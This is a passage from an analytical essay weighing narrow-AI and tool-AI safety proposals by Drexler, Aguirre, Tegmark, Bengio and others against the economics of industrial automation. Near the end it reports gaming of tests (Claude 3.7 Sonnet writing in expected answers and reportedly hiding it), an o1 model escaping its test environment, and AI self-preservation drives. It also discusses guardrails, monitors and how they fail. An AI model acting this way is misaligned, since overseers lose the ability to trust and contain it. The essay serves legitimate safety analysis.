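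Forethought's figures show why the early period could be important. Forethought supposes that a robot costs $100,000 and does every physical task as well as the most productive workers. Working day and night, it does as much as six average American labourers, who each earn about $40,000 a year. It would therefore produce $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. The slow robots in current factory trials are far less capable than this, but firms would buy general robots that performed this well even if better specialized machines were possible.

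Forethought also expects people to remain important during an earlier stage. A worker with a phone or headset could take instructions from an AI system that monitors the job and plans work across the whole factory. This would combine general software with the general-purpose bodies of workers whom employers can already hire, and would require no new machinery. A specialized machine would have to outperform workers guided by AI, not just today's workers.

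Specialized machines also take time to build. AI might finish a design in an hour, but the factory still has to get the parts, assemble the machine and fix whatever goes wrong. If this takes three months and the product sells for only a year, a firm that waits for the machines loses a quarter of the selling season. The firm could instead have people or general-purpose robots make the first units and switch to the specialized machines when they are ready, as some manufacturers already do with flexible equipment.

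## What this means for safety strategies built on narrow systems

Some plans for keeping advanced AI safe rely on narrow systems. But a company can now get narrow behaviour from a general model by writing a prompt, so anyone who proposes such a plan has to specify what should stay narrow. It could be the model, the job, or the range of actions the system may take by itself. They also have to explain why developers would accept the limits. The leading proposals differ on both points.

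### What each proposal would limit

Drexler's services model relies most on the market. He expected customers to prefer task-focused services anyway, and he saw much of their safety as a by-product of how engineers would build them. Drexler lists ways to constrain an AI system from outside, which should work even if nobody understands what happens inside its network:

- Control what information the system receives.
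- Train a smaller model to copy only part of what a large one can do, which engineers call distillation.
- Restart the system from a saved state, so that it keeps no unnecessary memories.
- Train it on examples of one kind of task.
- Combine several specialists when a job is too complex for one.
- Optimize it so heavily for its task that it has no computing power to spare for anything else.

Drexler argues that pushing a system to perform better on a bounded task tightens the limits on its behaviour, because effort spent on anything else is wasted. This contradicts a common worry that pushing for better performance will loosen those limits. His argument seems right if the score measures what people want. If the system can also score well by cheating, heavy optimization may encourage it to cheat.

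Developers could also watch which other services a system uses. In Drexler's example, a system that organizes food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, but a request for help making neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

None of these measures requires a person to approve each action, and not all of them require the system's knowledge to be narrow. A translation service, for example, can draw on broad knowledge of the world and still only translate.

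The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, would rely mainly on law. The institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) proposes sorting AI systems by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Intelligence here means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best.

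| Strong properties | Example | What the developer would need before release |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Nothing |
| One | AlphaFold | A safety audit |
| Two | OpenAI's o3 | Official approval of a numerical limit on the risk of major harm |
| All three | AGI | A certified mathematical proof that the system is controllable |

The proposal would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations until countries agreed to lift the limit.

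A self-driving car that drove as well as an expert would have two of the properties, autonomy and intelligence. It could still count as "Tool AI" under the institute's definition, which is AI that people can control with a level of assurance suited to its risk. It would not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense, because his tools leave every action to a person.

Aguirre asks for more human involvement than the tiers do. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, he writes that people should be central to what a system does and should not delegate important decisions to it. Where a system acts alone, he wants a numerical estimate of the probability that something will go wrong, with a justification for it. Robot engineers already rate their safety equipment this way.

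*Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) suggests using powerful neural networks without deploying them. A network would learn how to do a task, then write an ordinary program for it and a proof that the program meets a written specification. Customers would run only the program. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The Lean figure is probably out of date because general models did so much in Lean during 2026. Writing the specification may be harder than proving that a program meets it, and a proof doesn't help if the specification leaves out something important.

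Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, would let an AI system know as much as possible about everything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, goals, and affordances, which are the actions open to a system. Bengio and his colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to escape human control, so removing any one would prevent most of that risk. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would be highly intelligent but have no goals, and it could only estimate the probability that an answer is true.

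Bengio is now scientific director of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on this design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe roughly these steps:

- Software labels most statements in the training data as things that somebody said. It labels a much smaller number as facts, such as proved theorems.
- Developers train a network to explain the data by estimating how likely various claims are to be true. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the network should look for reasons why they would write it, instead of learning to repeat it.
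- Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after someone uses it.
- Before releasing an answer, other software asks the network how much harm the answer might cause, and withholds it if the risk is too high.

The ban on rewarding the predictor for consequences is meant to stop it from becoming an agent. To cause the harm that Bengio and colleagues consider, a predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They argue that such predictors are extremely rare among possible predictors and that nothing in training directly favours them. Under these assumptions, they prove that training is unlikely to produce one. The proof doesn't cover ordinary mistakes, and the paper gives requirements for the labelling software but no finished design. The paper therefore gives a reason to build and test the system, but not evidence that a working one is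 safe.

| Proposal | Limit on generality | Limit on autonomy | Why developers would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's services | Each service has a bounded task | Little; services can act alone | Customers get better results for less |
| Future of Life Institute's tiers | Strictest when combined with autonomy and intelligence | Strictest when combined with generality and intelligence | The law requires it |
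| Tegmark's verified programs | Each program follows one specification | None, once someone has verified the program | Proofs become cheap, or the law requires them |
| Bengio's predictor | None | The predictor can only estimate probabilities | It costs little more than an unsafe system, or the law requires it |

### What the industrial record supports

Drexler's economic assumption holds up well for stable, high-volume tasks. Car makers still press steel with dedicated dies, and Amazon kept buying shelf-carrying robots for more than a decade. Owners also made narrow machines more useful by changing the task, as when growers planted tomatoes that ripened together. AI developers can do the same. If a hospital always takes its X-rays from the same angle, a narrow program can read them more easily.

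The Future of Life Institute lists safer roads, better cancer diagnosis and protein folding among its examples of what Tool AI could achieve. These are mostly large, lasting problems, so specialized systems have a good chance of being competitive at them.

The record is much less encouraging for narrow systems where tasks vary or keep changing. People kept most of the work in final assembly, and Amazon still needs them to pick awkward items. In software, general agents have started to do such work themselves. Aguirre writes that nuclear physics doesn't need an AI physicist, because human physicists can use AI tools. He accepts that progress on disease would be slower without AGI. After general models resolved so many open problems in mathematics in 2026, that delay looks more harmful than it would have a few years earlier. But he also argues that it is safer to err by waiting, because people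 can build AGI later if they find a safe way, while some disasters are permanent.

Firms approved an industrial robot's program once and then let it run, so the industrial record gives no reason to expect that markets will keep a person approving each action. This is a problem for Aguirre's demand that people stay central to what AI systems do, at least when decisions are fast. It matters less for Drexler's services and Tegmark's verified programs, which can act on their own within their limits.

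A law could require people to approve an AI's decisions, but they can approve them without really checking. Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* describes signs that the US drone programme was turning its human overseers into rubber stamps, partly because the air force couldn't hire and keep enough pilots. So the law would also have to limit how many decisions each person handles.

### When a rule costs little

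A law that requires narrow systems costs almost nothing when they are already cheaper for the job. In the earlier break-even example, the bank with 10 million messages a month saves $190,000 a month on requests by using the specialized model, so it has reason to use that model without a law.

The law firm with 20,000 documents a year pays $400 for the general model. On the same figures, a specialized model that lasted only a year would cost it more than $62,500. A law requiring the specialized model would multiply the firm's bill by more than 150, giving the firm a strong reason to look for a way around the law.

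Drexler's model offers the firm a better option. If 1,000 similar firms shared one specialized model, each would pay about $83 a year, including the cost of its own requests. Whether narrow AI can compete on small jobs therefore depends partly on how similar customers' jobs are. A shared model seems realistic for checking leases, but not for whatever a small firm's lawyers need that week.

Narrow systems that hold their market today could lose it to general ones, as many dedicated welding machines in car body shops lost theirs to robots. If general AI models keep getting cheaper, regulators may have to enforce limits that firms now accept for their own reasons.

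Voluntary promises are unlikely to last where general agents are cheaper. The Future of Life Institute expects companies to abandon such promises rather than lose to competitors. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said much the same about the companies racing to build agents. He hopes to narrow the cost gap so that a safe system is also a good commercial choice.

Bengio's short-term plan is to use the predictor as a guardrail that checks what another company's agent proposes to do. The interviewer estimated that this would roughly double the computing cost, and he agreed. Suppose an agent uses $5 of computing to do a job that would cost $200 by hand. Adding the guardrail raises the cost to $10, which is still far less than a person would cost. But a rival without a guardrail could sell the same work for $6, so customers who care only about price would choose the rival unless the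 law required both companies to use guardrails.

Making developers liable for the harm they cause could close part of this gap. Aguirre would hold developers of systems with all three properties liable even if they had been careful, and treat developers of other systems more leniently. Suppose an unguarded agent causes $1 million of harm once in every 50,000 jobs. That averages $20 per job, so a liable company would have good reason to pay $5 per job for a guardrail that prevented most of the harm.

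This stops working when the harm is larger than the company can pay for. If one job in 10 billion caused a trillion dollars of harm, the average harm would be $100 per job. But a company worth $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it would expect to lose only $1 per job and wouldn't buy the $5 guardrail. For the largest risks, a government has to set requirements before anything goes wrong, or at least make companies carry enough insurance.

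Factory safety shows that such requirements can work. A firm that must pay for fences is at no disadvantage if its competitors must too. But a fence mainly protects people near the robot, so a country benefits from its own rules whatever other countries do. An AI agent in one country could harm people in another, so strategies that restrict general agents need international agreement much more than robot safety did. Bengio suggests a treaty under which countries would develop advanced AI safely, share its benefits and not use it to dominate others.

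Such agreements also need updating. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by 60% a year, a model that now takes 10²⁷ operations to train would take about 10²⁵ in five years. A fixed limit on training computation would then permit systems it was meant to prevent.

### Narrow systems in combination

Narrow systems may together form a general one. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes how general intelligence might first appear in a network of limited agents, a "patchwork AGI". In the paper's example, one agent has to write a financial report. It asks a second to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them. None of the four could write the report alone.

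Tomašev and colleagues, who cite Drexler as a forerunner, expect specialists to be common because they are cheaper. If Drexler is right about costs, the market will also supply the parts for a patchwork AGI. Developers normally test one system at a time, so perhaps nobody would notice when the network of specialists became generally capable.

A network of narrow systems can have a broad set of abilities without being an agent with goals of its own. Amazon's warehouses combine thousands of narrow robots under shared software and show no sign of having such goals. But engineers decided how those robots would work together, and the robots can't hire better ones. AI agents that can find and pay one another have far more freedom. Drexler was concerned that services might behave like agents when combined, and thought the question needed more study.

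Tomašev and colleagues propose several layers of protection. Agents would trade with one another in a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the financial system. Monitors would look for stable groups of agents that could do things no member could do alone. People would also check outputs such as payments before they affected the outside world. Firms will want to drop this human check first because it slows the work, just as approving each weld would slow a factory robot.

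Drexler proposes having independent services check one another. This is much less useful if the checkers are copies of the same model. Suppose each of three checkers misses one dangerous plan in ten. One plan in 1,000 gets past all three if their mistakes are independent, but one in ten does if they all miss the same plans. Barnett expected most services to be modified versions of a few general models, so a rule might need to require checkers from different developers, trained on different data.

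### Misuse and rare dangerous agents

A narrow system can also be dangerous if someone misuses it. Aguirre points out that a person who wants chemical weapons today has to pay a team of chemists and persuade them to do something plainly wrong. With an AI tool, that person could get the skill without having to persuade anyone. He thinks improved safeguards may be enough for systems that companies control, but not for systems that anyone can download and modify, because users can remove the safeguards. He would therefore restrict what developers release to the public.

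Bengio's predictor has the same weakness, because an honest estimate of whether a poison would work is useful to a poisoner. Both of his teams acknowledge this, and the 2025 paper says that technical measures can't solve it without laws and treaties. Limiting the model's autonomy also doesn't limit the autonomy of the finished product, because someone could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having a simple program carry out the answers.

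Bengio has since made a version of this part of his plan. He told 80,000 Hours that the world is demanding agents and that he intends to build one by using the predictor to identify which actions would safely achieve a user's goal. This is a sensible response to the market, but the original proposal was attractive partly because it avoided agents. The new version needs its own safety argument, which he said he was working on.

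A few general agents might also account for most of the danger even if nearly all AI systems are narrow. Suppose a million narrow systems each have a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe this year, while ten general agents each have a one-in-a-thousand chance. Together, the narrow systems would pose about a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe and the agents about 1%, so the agents would account for roughly nine-tenths of the total risk.

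These probabilities are invented, but they show why market share is a poor measure of safety. Even if Drexler is right that specialized systems will do nearly all the work, the remaining agents could still determine whether things go well. Factory robots are a poor guide here, because even the worst robot can usually hurt only people within its reach.

Drexler replies that highly capable services would exist before such agents and could help people detect or control them. Ten systems are also easier to inspect than a million. If only a few companies can afford to train the most capable general models, regulators can concentrate on those companies and leave most users of narrow systems alone. The Future of Life Institute's tiers have this advantage, but they would become harder to enforce if dangerous agents became cheap to build.

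### Tools that become agents in training

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that developers can keep a capable AI system a tool even if they want to. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that engineers train an AI instead of designing its behaviour directly, and that training can reward things nobody asked for. For example, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed programming tests by writing in the expected answers instead of solving the problem, and some users reported that it hid this. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to become more driven as developers train them on harder and longer tasks, because those tasks require more initiative. They add that companies are making agents on purpose because customers and investors want them.

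The Claude example is good evidence that a score can reward cheating, and that possibility is the weak point in Drexler's argument about optimization. It is much weaker evidence that training produces lasting goals, since a model can learn to cheat on tests without developing any goal beyond passing them.

Their examples are also general language models. A program that only predicts protein shapes gets no practice at overcoming unexpected obstacles, so it is much less likely to learn how. Their argument is strongest for long, varied tasks, where narrow systems also have the most trouble competing, so developers who want to avoid agents face both a technical and a commercial problem on those tasks.

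Bengio accepts much of the diagnosis. He thinks AI systems can pick up a drive for self-preservation by imitating people, and that rewarding them for results makes this worse. He proposes avoiding both kinds of training, which addresses the problem more directly than telling a finished model to behave like a tool. If the method works but the predictor is much less capable than ordinary models, though, few companies will use it unless the law requires it.

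### Narrow permissions for a general model

Developers may not need narrow models. A company could give a general model one bounded job, with access only to the files and programs the job requires. Most of Drexler's safeguards would still apply, because a developer can limit a general model's information, erase its memory after each job and watch which services it uses.

When factories set up a flexible robot arm for one job, safety engineers assess each installation separately. A regulator could likewise assess each use of an AI model. The same model would need few safeguards when sorting messages into ten categories, but many when controlling a bank's payments.

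A robot arm can't get out of its fence, but a general model might be able to escape the environment meant to contain it. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an OpenAI model, o1, that got out of its test environment to fix some broken tests. Its aim was harmless, but a barrier is weak if it holds only while the model doesn't look for a way through.

A light curtain around a welding machine needs no information about welding, because it only has to detect that someone is there. An AI guardrail has to judge what an action would lead to, which can be nearly as hard as choosing the action. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards. In an interview, Bengio said that it could use less computing because it specializes in predicting harm. Both could be true, but someone would have to test whether a specialist can keep up with a much larger general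 agent that is looking for its mistakes.

Permissions are also much easier to change than machinery. Rebuilding a transfer machine takes months, while an employee can give an AI model access to another database in a minute, perhaps to finish an urgent job. Most robot deaths happened during maintenance, and AI developers should expect similar trouble when engineers lift a model's restrictions to find a fault. After such work, developers could check whether anyone has changed the approved safety settings, as robot engineers do.

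Distillation gives more lasting protection. If a small model has learned only how to check invoices, mistakenly giving it access to the payment system doesn't give it the skill to plan a fraud. Bengio and colleagues suggest making narrow agents this way and adding a guardrail. The small model may also save money on a job with millions of requests, but hardly anyone will pay to make one for a job that comes up twice a year, so safety there will depend on how well the permissions hold.
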